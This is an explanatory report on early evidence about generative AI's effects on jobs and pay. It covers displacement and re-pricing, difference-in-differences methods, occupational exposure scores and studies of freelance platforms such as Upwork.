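# Early evidence on AI, job displacement and wages

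## What counts as displacement or re-pricing, and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It reached the general public on 30 November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, more than 40 percent of employed Americans in one national household survey used AI at work, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Some of the people who build these systems expect them to cause severe job losses. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of unemployment as high as 20 percent. The effects economists have measured so far are smaller and harder to interpret. Total employment shows little sign of damage, but young people in the occupations where AI is most useful have fared worse, for reasons economists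 still dispute.

AI can affect workers by changing the number of jobs or what those jobs pay. Displacement is a fall in the demand for workers because AI does tasks they used to do. Dismissals are its most visible form, but it can also happen without them. If a translation agency with ten translators buys a translation system and doesn't replace one who retires, there is one job fewer for applicants. Re-pricing is a change in what a kind of work pays because of AI, whether or not the number of jobs changes. The same agency might keep all ten translators but halve their pay per page because they now correct machine drafts. Pay could also rise if the system handled the routine pages and left the difficult ones to translators.

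Employers' total spending on a kind of work equals the number of workers times their average pay. If AI cuts that spending by a tenth, employment, average pay or both can fall. A study that measures only employment or only wages can therefore miss the loss.

### Shrinking, or growing more slowly

Employment in an occupation declines in absolute terms when fewer people work in it than before. It declines in relative terms when it grows more slowly than employment elsewhere, or more slowly than it used to, even if it is still rising. Public debate about AI often confuses the two.

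Programming is an example of a relative decline. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, tracks employment in the American occupations that involve the most coding. Employment in them kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than before, so a simple count of coders would show no loss.

Other figures combine lost jobs with missing growth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report an employment gap of about 19 percent for Americans aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, meaning occupations where AI could do or speed up much of the work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.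 For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, and 89 is 19 percent below 110. Roughly half of the gap is therefore lost jobs, and half is growth that did not happen. The missing growth is a loss to people looking for work, but its size depends on the assumption that the exposed jobs would otherwise have grown by 10 percent too. If some young people took less exposed jobs because they could not find exposed ones, they raised the 10 percent figure, and the gap overstates the missing growth.

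### Why theory does not settle the direction

Most economists don't think it is obvious that a machine that does people's work must reduce the demand for people, and their usual reason comes from a model built on tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) gives the example of a receptionist. Software may do all of the proofreading and speed up the transcription, while greeting visitors stays the same.

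Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of workers' tasks to machines the displacement effect. Automation also makes output cheaper to produce, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for people to do the remaining tasks. Over time, new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, and these always raise demand for labour. The displacement effect is therefore narrower than displacement as defined above, since a firm can hand tasks to a machine and still end up with more staff.

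A hypothetical firm adds $1 million of value a year and pays $600,000 of that in wages. It gives some of its tasks to AI, and the workers' share drops from 60 to 50 percent. If nothing else changes, the wage bill falls to $500,000. To bring it back to $600,000, the value the firm adds would have to reach $1.2 million. That might happen if the AI is far cheaper than the people it replaces, but not if it is barely cheaper, because customers would hardly notice the saving. A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

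Critics of the model include Chanoi, who points out that a job is more than its list of tasks, that doing one task often feeds into another, and that forecasts made this way are estimates of what could happen and can't replace observing what actually happens.

How much more customers buy depends on how strongly they respond to price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, an economist at Boston University, boils this down to one line. Let each worker produce A units and earn a wage w, and let competition push the price down to the labour cost of a unit, so that p = w/A. Customers want D(p) units at that price. The industry then needs

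L = D(p) / A

workers. When A rises, the division by A cuts jobs, while the lower price raises D. The outcome turns on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1 percent fall in price. For small changes, a 1 percent gain in productivity changes employment by (ε − 1) percent. Above 1, jobs grow, and below 1 they shrink.

Take an imaginary industry of 100 people who build websites and earn $50,000 each. AI lets every one of them build a quarter more.

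| | Before AI | After AI, weak response to price (ε = 0.5) | After AI, strong response to price (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites per worker | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Price of a website | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Websites sold | 1,000 | 1,118 | 1,563 |
| Workers needed | 100 | 89 | 125 |

The technology is the same in both cases. Eleven people lose their places in one, and the industry hires 25 in the other.

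Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. Demand then became less elastic. People buy first for the uses they value most, and once cloth is cheap enough to cover nearly all of those uses, a further price cut sells little more. The industry that wove broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade accounts for some of the decline.

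Software may still be in the hiring phase. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that output per American developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Real software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, and by February 2026 the country had over 400,000 more developers than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen acknowledges that three years is a short series, and these totals cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes of demand for software. They also don't contradict Crane and Soto, since an occupation can reach record size and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. The formula also assumes that AI makes workers more productive and does not replace them outright. If software needed no human labour, demand for it would create no jobs for developers.

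Crane and Soto think a strong response to price is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and come up with new products. If they are right, the first few years of data will tend to show the losses before the gains.

### Comparing with a world that never happened

Measuring AI's effect on employment means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe that second outcome. An experiment would come closest to showing it. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) describes a hypothetical experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms and tracks them for months or years, but he had no such experiment to use. Most researchers instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period.

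A difference-in-differences estimate uses four averages. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method with an example unrelated to AI. In 2014 some American states opened Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more adults, and other states did not. The figures below are deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64.

| | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
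|---|---|---|---|
| States that expanded Medicaid | 322.7 | 326.5 | +3.7 |
| States that did not | 376.4 | 382.7 | +6.3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.6 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded figures. The change in the expanding states alone would suggest that Medicaid caused 3.7 extra deaths. Comparing the two groups only in 2014 would suggest that it prevented 56, but most of that gap already existed. Subtracting the other group's change from the expanding states' change gives 2.6 fewer deaths. Baker and colleagues offer this number as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect.

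Research on AI usually compares occupations that are more and less exposed to it, before and after November 2022. According to SIEPR, for instance, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The difference is −0.08 points, so on this measure the most exposed workers have done no worse than the least exposed.

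The method suits AI less well than Medicaid, because some states stayed out of the Medicaid expansion, whereas ChatGPT became available to every occupation on the same day. Studies of AI therefore compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and they would estimate zero effect if AI raised or lowered employment equally everywhere. Using November 2022 as the starting point is also a simplification. Crane and Soto acknowledge that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was available earlier and that later models were much better at programming. They use that month because it is probably when most managers first realised what the technology might do for productivity. Interest rates and working from home were also changing around then, and economists still disagree about how much of the pattern those changes explain.

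### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the averages of the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at quite different levels, as the states did. There is no random assignment to make the groups comparable, as there is in a randomised trial, and Baker and colleagues stress that the assumption may not hold when people choose who gets the treatment.

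Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out two further conditions. The event must have no effect before it happens, and what happens to one group must not affect the other. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because people who cannot find work in one occupation look for it in another.

Whether a study measures employment in headcounts or growth rates can also change the answer, because parallel trends can hold for one measure and fail for the other. If an occupation with 100,000 workers and another with a million both grow by 10 percent, their trends are parallel in percentages, but the first gains 10,000 workers and the second gains 100,000.

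Researchers can't test the assumption directly, so they check whether the groups were already drifting apart in the years before the event. Such a drift is called a pre-trend, and if there is one, the later gap may only be its continuation. An event study shows this by repeating the subtraction for every month or quarter against one fixed base period, usually the last before the event, and plotting the results. In a reassuring plot, the points stay close to zero until the event and then move away.

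Plots showing parallel trends before an event can still mislead, because the groups may diverge afterward for unrelated reasons. Boys and girls grow at about the same pace until the age of 13 or so and then diverge, so a comparison around boys' bar mitzvahs could wrongly suggest that the ceremony makes them taller. Noisy data can also hide a pre-trend, meaning a difference in trends before the event. Roth and colleagues consider a case in which the event has no effect and the groups drift apart at a steady rate, by as much after the event as before it. If the drift is faint enough for the check to miss it half the time, researchers will find a false effect half the time, rather than the one time in twenty that the usual standard allows. One remedy is to test whether the result holds after allowing for the groups to have diverged for other reasons by as much as they ever did before the event.

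In practice researchers run a regression, which does the subtraction and handles many groups and dates at once:

Y = (unit effect) + (period effect) + β × (exposed and after the event) + error

The first two terms are fixed effects. A unit effect absorbs permanent differences between occupations or firms, and a period effect absorbs whatever affects everybody in a given month. With two groups and two dates, β equals the number calculated by hand from the table. To remove more, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also gives each firm its own effect in each period, so it compares exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm at the same time. Chandar, one of the team, explains that this removes shocks to a firm's hiring as a whole. A shock that hits only the jobs that happen to be exposed to AI would remain, however much firm data the study had.

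Crane and Soto use public survey data that doesn't identify firms, so they calculate how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's staff, and treat the rest of the change as specific to the occupation. About 40 percent of coders work in a single industry, computer systems design, which is largely contract programming. Without this adjustment, a slump there would look like an effect of AI.

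Estimates are also subject to chance. Baker and colleagues report a standard error of 1.5 for the Medicaid estimate of −2.6. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −5.5 to +0.3. If researchers could draw the sample repeatedly, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. This interval includes zero, so the estimated fall in deaths could be due to chance. When Baker and colleagues weight every county equally instead of by population, the estimate becomes +0.1, with an interval from about −7 to +7. This does not show that there was no effect, because the data are consistent with both seven deaths prevented and seven deaths caused. A precise null is an estimate near zero with an interval narrow enough to rule out any sizeable effect. Some papers that report finding no effect of AI on jobs have precise nulls, while others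 have intervals too wide to rule out sizeable effects. Confidence intervals account only for chance, so they do not capture the bias that arises if the trends were not parallel.

### The records, and what is missing from them

No dataset lists the people who have lost work to AI, so researchers use records and surveys made for other purposes. Gaps in these sources limit what a study can find.

Payroll files come from companies that pay wages on behalf of employers. The best known in this field are from ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Files of that size let researchers follow a group as narrow as software developers aged 22 to 25 month by month. But ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find larger gaps for young workers in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Their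 pay figures also leave out bonuses and company shares, which employers can often cut more easily than base pay.

Denmark keeps registers that link employees to their employers, cover nearly everyone, and follow people from job to job. The registers contain nothing about AI, so the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about it and matched the answers to the registers. Their results differ from some American ones, and Chandar considers it unsettled whether the cause is Danish institutions, how each study measures AI use, or the statistics.

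The closest American equivalent comes from unemployment insurance. Every quarter, employers report each worker's pay to the state, and the Census Bureau turns these reports into statistics on hiring. The reports generally leave out occupation, which is how exposure is defined, so Lee Tucker, who used the Census Bureau's figures to study early-career hiring, had to compare industries within states instead. Claims for unemployment benefit, a separate record from the same system, are published weekly and are the quickest sign of layoffs, but they barely capture jobs that employers never offered. Graduates with no work history usually cannot claim, and neither can most freelancers.

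Household surveys include the self-employed and people without work. The main American one is the Current Population Survey, which represents the whole country and is the monthly source of the official unemployment rate. Its sample is too small to study narrow groups well, because few respondents are left once a researcher limits it to one age group in one occupation. Even the much larger American Community Survey leaves wide uncertainty about young workers. The Current Population Survey also has no data for October 2025, so Crane and Soto interpolated between September and November.

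Private firms such as Revelio Labs collect online résumés and job advertisements in bulk. Résumés show seniority and career moves, which payroll files often lack, but only for people who post them. Advertisements show what employers want, but not whether they hire anyone. Some researchers count a firm as having adopted AI if it advertises for AI skills. Chandar suspects that this misses a lot of adoption, since a company whose staff all use chatbots may never mention it in an advertisement.

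Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork record each contract's date, type of work and price. These records are the best place to look for re-pricing because freelancers and clients agree a new price for each job, so an annual salary review doesn't delay changes. But they cover a small and unusual part of the labour market, and they don't show whether someone who stops winning contracts has found a better job elsewhere. Like the payroll and résumé files, they are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, as Chanoi notes.

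## Exposure: how economists decide which jobs AI can affect

The main American surveys of workers include no questions about AI, and payroll files list job titles and pay but not the software people use. Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers therefore match each occupation to an exposure score, which estimates how much of the occupation's work AI could do or speed up or, in newer versions, how much of it people already use AI for. So a study that reports falling employment in "AI-exposed jobs" is usually based on job titles, with no data on whether anybody in those jobs uses AI.

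### Building the score

The most widely used exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations into tasks. The version they used listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations.

The researchers asked whether a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, for instance to handle images, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model each rated the tasks, and many employment studies use GPT-4's ratings.

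An occupation's score, usually written β, is the weighted average of its task ratings. Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplementary ones. Here is the calculation for an imaginary insurance clerk with eight core and four supplementary tasks.

| Rating | Core tasks (weight 2) | Supplementary tasks (weight 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone halves the time (1) | 3 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
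| Extra software needed (0.5) | 3 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Time not halved (0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 20, so the clerk scores 11/20, or 0.55. Eloundou and colleagues intended the score to measure potential impact, so 0.55 doesn't mean that AI will do 55 percent of the clerk's work. The score also doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

Researchers then match the scores to their employment data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, translate the O*NET codes into the older occupation codes that the payroll company uses. About 30 percent of their payroll sample has no job title, and they fill in the title from the same worker's other records where they can. They sort the occupations into five groups (quintiles) from least to most exposed. Sorting loses the size of the differences, so the clerk at 0.55 could be in the same group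 as someone at 0.9.

Two numbers in this method are judgement calls. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50 percent time saving is "somewhat arbitrary", and a British index, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), uses 25 percent instead. The half weight for tasks that need extra software matters even more. The clerk would score 0.35 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.75 if they counted in full. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) varies this weight for the whole American workforce. It finds 5.5 million people in occupations scoring above 0.5 when such tasks get no credit, 36.2 million when they get half credit, and 74.1 million when they get full credit. Headline counts of "exposed" workers therefore depend heavily on a weight that Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle.

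### Scores from observed use

Since 2025, AI companies have been publishing data on how people use their products. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) launched the Anthropic Economic Index with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which used software to match each of a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to the closest O*NET task. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 37 percent of the conversations. About 36 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 percent showed it in at least three quarters.

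The index also sorts conversations by how the person works with the model. In automation use, people hand over the task and take the result, or give corrections until the model has finished it. In complementary use, they ask for explanations, develop a piece of work with the model over several rounds, or have it check their own work. Anthropic calls this second kind "augmentation", but Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer "complementary" because "augmenting" already has a different, technical meaning in growth economics.

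Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of Claude use as complementary and 43 percent as automation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* from autumn 2025 found that the share of conversations in which people simply delegated a task had risen from 27 to 39 percent, and that automation had overtaken complementary use for the first time. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, Anthropic classed 77 percent of use as automation, compared with about 50 percent in the chatbot.

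These labels describe conversations, and reading them as effects on jobs is a stretch. The logs don't record what people do with the output. Someone who requests a whole report in one message and then spends the afternoon rewriting it counts as automating. Someone who used to pay a freelance designer for a logo and now goes through ten rounds with the model instead counts as complementary use, even though the designer has lost the work.

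In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) scored occupations using 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. They separate what the user wants from what the AI does. If a user asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's goal is a repair, while the AI's action is teaching. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common. An activity adds to an occupation's score if it appears often enough in the conversations, and it adds more when the AI usually completes the request and can handle much of the activity. The scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

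Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a report for Anthropic, combine the two approaches. They count a task as covered if it scored 0.5 or above in the 2023 ratings and appears at least 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic. They give fully automated use full weight and complementary use half weight, then average across tasks according to the time each one takes. If the insurance clerk spends 30 percent of the day on tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely, 20 percent on tasks that they do with its help, and the rest on tasks with no qualifying use, the score is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.40.

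Eloundou and colleagues gave a half weight to tasks that needed additional software, whereas here it goes to tasks in which a person stays involved. The weight here assumes that complementary use threatens a job half as much as automation does. Theory gives no particular reason for a half, since an employer may need more or fewer workers when each becomes more productive.

Coverage is far below the 2023 estimates of what is possible. Those estimates put 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations within reach of language models, but Claude covers 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that laws, missing software and the need for human checking account for some of the difference. For example, authorising drug refills is fully exposed in the 2023 estimates, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone use Claude for it.

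Their measure still depends on the older one, so it isn't an independent check. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task rated 0 in 2023 stays at 0 however many people use Claude for it. This excludes little Claude use so far, about 3 percent.

### Where the scores go wrong

High exposure doesn't mean high adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of workers which tasks they use AI for. In 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but a St. Louis Fed column on the survey reports that the share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations. Exposure scores explain about half of the variation in use across workers. People doing very similar work often differ, with some using AI for many of their tasks and others for none.

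Comparing exposed occupations with others can hide real effects. Suppose AI eliminated 10 percent of jobs wherever people adopted it, and adoption reached 40 percent of work in exposed occupations and 20 percent elsewhere. Exposed occupations would lose 4 percent of their jobs and the others 2 percent, so the comparison would show a gap of only 2 percentage points.

Another problem with scores built from chat logs is that chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, calculate that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. The logs also don't show who is typing, so a question about nutrition might come from a dietitian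 or from someone on a diet.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure score matters by running the same difference-in-differences regression on 13.1 million survey records with ten versions of the score. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. When they used Claude's business traffic instead of its consumer traffic, the estimates changed from negative to positive, though the positive estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they reweighted the scores by each occupation's share of employment, the estimate from Massenkoff and McCrory's measure shrank by 93 percent and the one from Copilot by 42 percent.

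I wouldn't read the 93 percent as the share of the effect that was spurious.

Programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude is good at programming, so the reweighting also removes some real exposure. The result still shows that an estimate based on one company's logs depends heavily on who that company's customers are.

The 2023 ratings are also getting old. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) asked three newer models the same question about the same tasks. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job ranged from 14 to 51 percent depending on the model. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Sorting occupations into quintiles removes differences in overall level between models,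 but not differences in ranking.

Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks with seven models, gave them recent news and research to consult, and adjusted the results to match Claude use. Most occupations kept roughly their old rank, but some moved a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. General pediatricians, who had scored 0.48, dropped to 0.05, and the score for court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21.

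Much of the agreement between old and new scores comes from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its occupation scores correlate at about 0.91 with the 2023 scores, but the correlation drops to about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. Some of that drop is expected because the two scores measure different things. Mouchel and colleagues similarly found that, among tasks the 2023 ratings had judged feasible, the ratings were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people use Claude for. Rai compares three well-known scores and argues that the 2023 ratings are largely a new label for how much thinking a job involves.

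Comparisons between more and less exposed workers are hard to interpret because desk workers, who tend to be more exposed, differ from manual workers in many ways besides AI. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure, using data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47 percent more, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, against 4.5 percent of the unexposed. The Copilot score is less closely linked to pay, with a correlation of only 0.13. Exposed work is also easier to do from home, and Goldschlag warns that remote-work policies could explain changes in employment that look like effects of AI.

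The pandemic, a shock unrelated to AI, raised unemployment much more among less exposed workers, who more often have to work in person. Researchers can adjust for education, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, so adjusting for it could remove some of the effect being measured.

### A teacher and a lawyer

Teaching scores high on several of these measures. Handa and colleagues found AI use in 75 percent of the tasks listed for foreign language and literature teachers, including planning courses. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels a teacher's task of preparing, administering and grading tests as automation because 62 percent of the matching Claude conversations were automation, even though a chatbot can't hand out the tests or stop students from copying.

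An imaginary schoolteacher has 20 equally weighted tasks. AI could halve the time needed for 12 of them, such as marking and writing to parents, but not for the other eight, which happen in the classroom. The teacher's exposure score is 0.6. If the classroom tasks fill 70 percent of the week, weighting by time lowers the score to 0.3. Even the lower score is a poor guide to displacement. A school with 30 classes running at the same time needs 30 teachers, however quickly they do their marking. AI might reduce their evening work or improve their lessons without removing any posts.

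A law firm might have ten lawyers who spend 60 percent of their time on research and drafting and the rest in court or with clients. Massenkoff and McCrory class representing clients in court as something AI cannot do, so the lawyers, like the teacher, have core work that AI can't take over. But if AI halves the time spent on research and drafting, each lawyer has 30 percent of the week free, and the firm, unlike the school, can divide the remaining work among seven people. The lawyers and the teacher could have the same exposure score but face quite different risks.

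Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their analysis would "largely be invalidated" if jobs did not really break down into tasks. That worry is greatest for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, and Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that the newer models' ratings differ most for these jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory also cite work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that, in jobs whose tasks depend closely on one another, employment may not change until AI has reached all of them. The outcome for the law firm also depends on clients: if cheaper legal work brought in enough new cases, all ten lawyers would stay busy.

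## Freelance markets and workplace roll-outs

Economists found their first measurable losses from AI in freelance markets because clients there can change what they buy quickly. On websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, clients post short jobs, freelancers bid for them, and the contract ends when the freelancer delivers, so a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. A shop owner who pays a freelancer for product descriptions can try ChatGPT on the next one, while a law firm that needs fewer lawyers may take years to shrink. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Xiang Hui, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), a news piece from the university's business school. Most of this research covers at most the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were far weaker than they are in 2026.

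### How much work disappeared

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, the monthly jobs of writers, proofreaders and copy-editors fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. The team repeated the comparison for designers, artists and image editors, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Midjourney, a similar program, followed in July. Jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent. Finding nearly the same result for different workers at a different date makes it less likely that the writers' losses came from an unrelated slump in late 2022.

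The writers' loss of work was probably several times larger than the 2 percent estimate. Only 18 percent of the freelancers started any job in an average month, so most of the monthly counts are zeros. Hui and colleagues put the counts through a function that behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros. A change in the result can be read as a percentage when the counts are large, but not when they are 0 or 1. They also estimate that the chance of a writer starting a new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is easier to interpret. They put that at about a tenth of the baseline, though it is closer to a fifteenth when measured against the 18 percent average. The team also collected the profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had already given up and closed an account is missing. On the other hand, the earnings estimate shrinks to 3.5 percent and is no longer statistically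 significant when they drop their control variables.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, measured client demand rather than freelancers' outcomes, using about 1.4 million job postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. They used an algorithm to group the postings by the skills listed, then compared writing, software and engineering with data entry, audio services and video services, which they considered less exposed to AI. Their 2024 working paper gives the averages needed to redo the main calculation by hand. The figures are natural logarithms of the number of postings per week and country.

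| Kind of work | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, apps and websites | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Data entry (comparison) | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio services (comparison) | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video services (comparison) | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

The three comparison groups fell by 0.13 on average. Subtracting that from the fall in writing leaves a drop of 0.36 in the logarithm, or 30 percent. The same calculation gives 21 percent for software and about 10 percent for engineering. Demirci and colleagues estimate a relative fall of 21 percent for writing, software and engineering together within eight months.

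The estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. Postings for data entry fell as much as those for engineering. Compared with data entry alone, writing would be down 22 percent, software 11 percent and engineering not at all. The published figures are too small if AI was already taking over data entry, and too large if audio and video work held up for other reasons, such as growing demand for online video. The estimate is also based on only six kinds of work, which makes its margin of error hard to determine. Two of the alternative methods the team tried give a fall of about 16 percent, and writing falls the most under every method.

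A further check supports AI as the cause. The team used Google data to measure how often people searched for ChatGPT together with each kind of work. Postings fell more for the kinds of work where these searches rose more, by about 8 percent for each standard deviation in searches.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, use data on postings, bids and payments for 1.6 million jobs on a leading platform between September 2021 and August 2023. In the parts of the market closest to what language models do, they report 22 percent fewer postings, 17 percent fewer bids and 31.5 percent lower total payments, all relative to the rest of the market. These figures treat changes in logarithms as percentages. The conversion that Demirci and colleagues use would give 20, 15 and 27 percent, so the two teams agree closely on postings. Liu and colleagues estimate the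 lost business at about $10 million a year across the platform. These markets are small, and the loss is trivial compared with any national wage bill.

Job postings fell faster than freelancers left, so each remaining posting in the parts of the market exposed to AI attracted about 14 percent more bids.

### Whose work it was

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied the same period in finer detail in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. They sorted more than 3 million postings into 116 skill groups and labelled each group with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, checking its labels by hand. A skill was *substitutable* if a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. It was *complementary* if a non-expert still couldn't, but an expert could use the model to do the job in half the time. All other skills counted as unaffected. Ordinary exposure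 scores don't separate substitutable skills from complementary ones. Postings for substitutable skills fell by 24 percent relative to unaffected ones, while postings for complementary skills showed no clear change overall.

As with the young workers in the payroll data, much of the 24 percent is growth that didn't happen. Postings for unaffected skills rose by 17 percent, and those for substitutable skills fell by about 11 percent. (Teutloff and colleagues give 7 percent, but they reach it by adding percentages taken on different bases.)

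Within the substitutable group, postings for "About us" web pages fell by 59 percent, property descriptions by 52 percent, translation between Western European languages by 23 percent and blog writing by 20 percent. Fiction, script writing and translation into Arabic or Hebrew held up better. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. These estimates for single skills are rough, because some groups were already following different trends before ChatGPT and, with 71 estimates, a few will look large by chance. The pattern still makes sense, since the models of the time were better at Western European languages and stock phrases.

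The studies disagree most about programming. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sums up the platform research as losses for language work and gains for technical work. Teutloff and colleagues largely support this, labelling most programming complementary to AI, although they found falls in postings for common web languages such as JavaScript and HTML. Demirci and colleagues, however, found a 21 percent fall in software postings. The comparison groups may explain some of the gap, since one team compared software with audio, video and data entry, and the other with a broad mix that included graphic design.

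The supply of programmers was changing too. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who bid for work both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that they shifted their bids toward programming. ChatGPT had made programming easier to enter, and programming jobs paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs. Freelancers with better ratings and higher earnings per bid made most of the moves, and those who moved earned more as a result. Good programmers on these sites in 2023 therefore faced both falling demand and new competitors.

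Experience did not protect writers on Upwork. Hui and colleagues found that writers' earnings fell about two and a half times as much for freelancers with the site's "Top Rated" badge as for those without it. Freelancers with higher success rates or higher hourly rates also lost more. Part of the difference may arise because freelancers who rarely find work have less to lose than those who are usually busy. The researchers also observed the badges only in April 2023, after the change. Even so, the results do not support the idea that only mediocre writers lost earnings.

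Hui and colleagues offer several explanations but can't choose between them, because they have no data on who used AI. Good writers may have been doing the work that was easiest to hand over to AI. Weaker writers may have gained more from using AI themselves, which narrowed the difference in quality that clients used to pay for. Good writers also charged more and did not cut their prices much, so they looked expensive next to a program that cost almost nothing.

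### Prices moved less than expected

With more people bidding for each job, economists would expect prices on these sites to fall. The evidence that they did is surprisingly thin.

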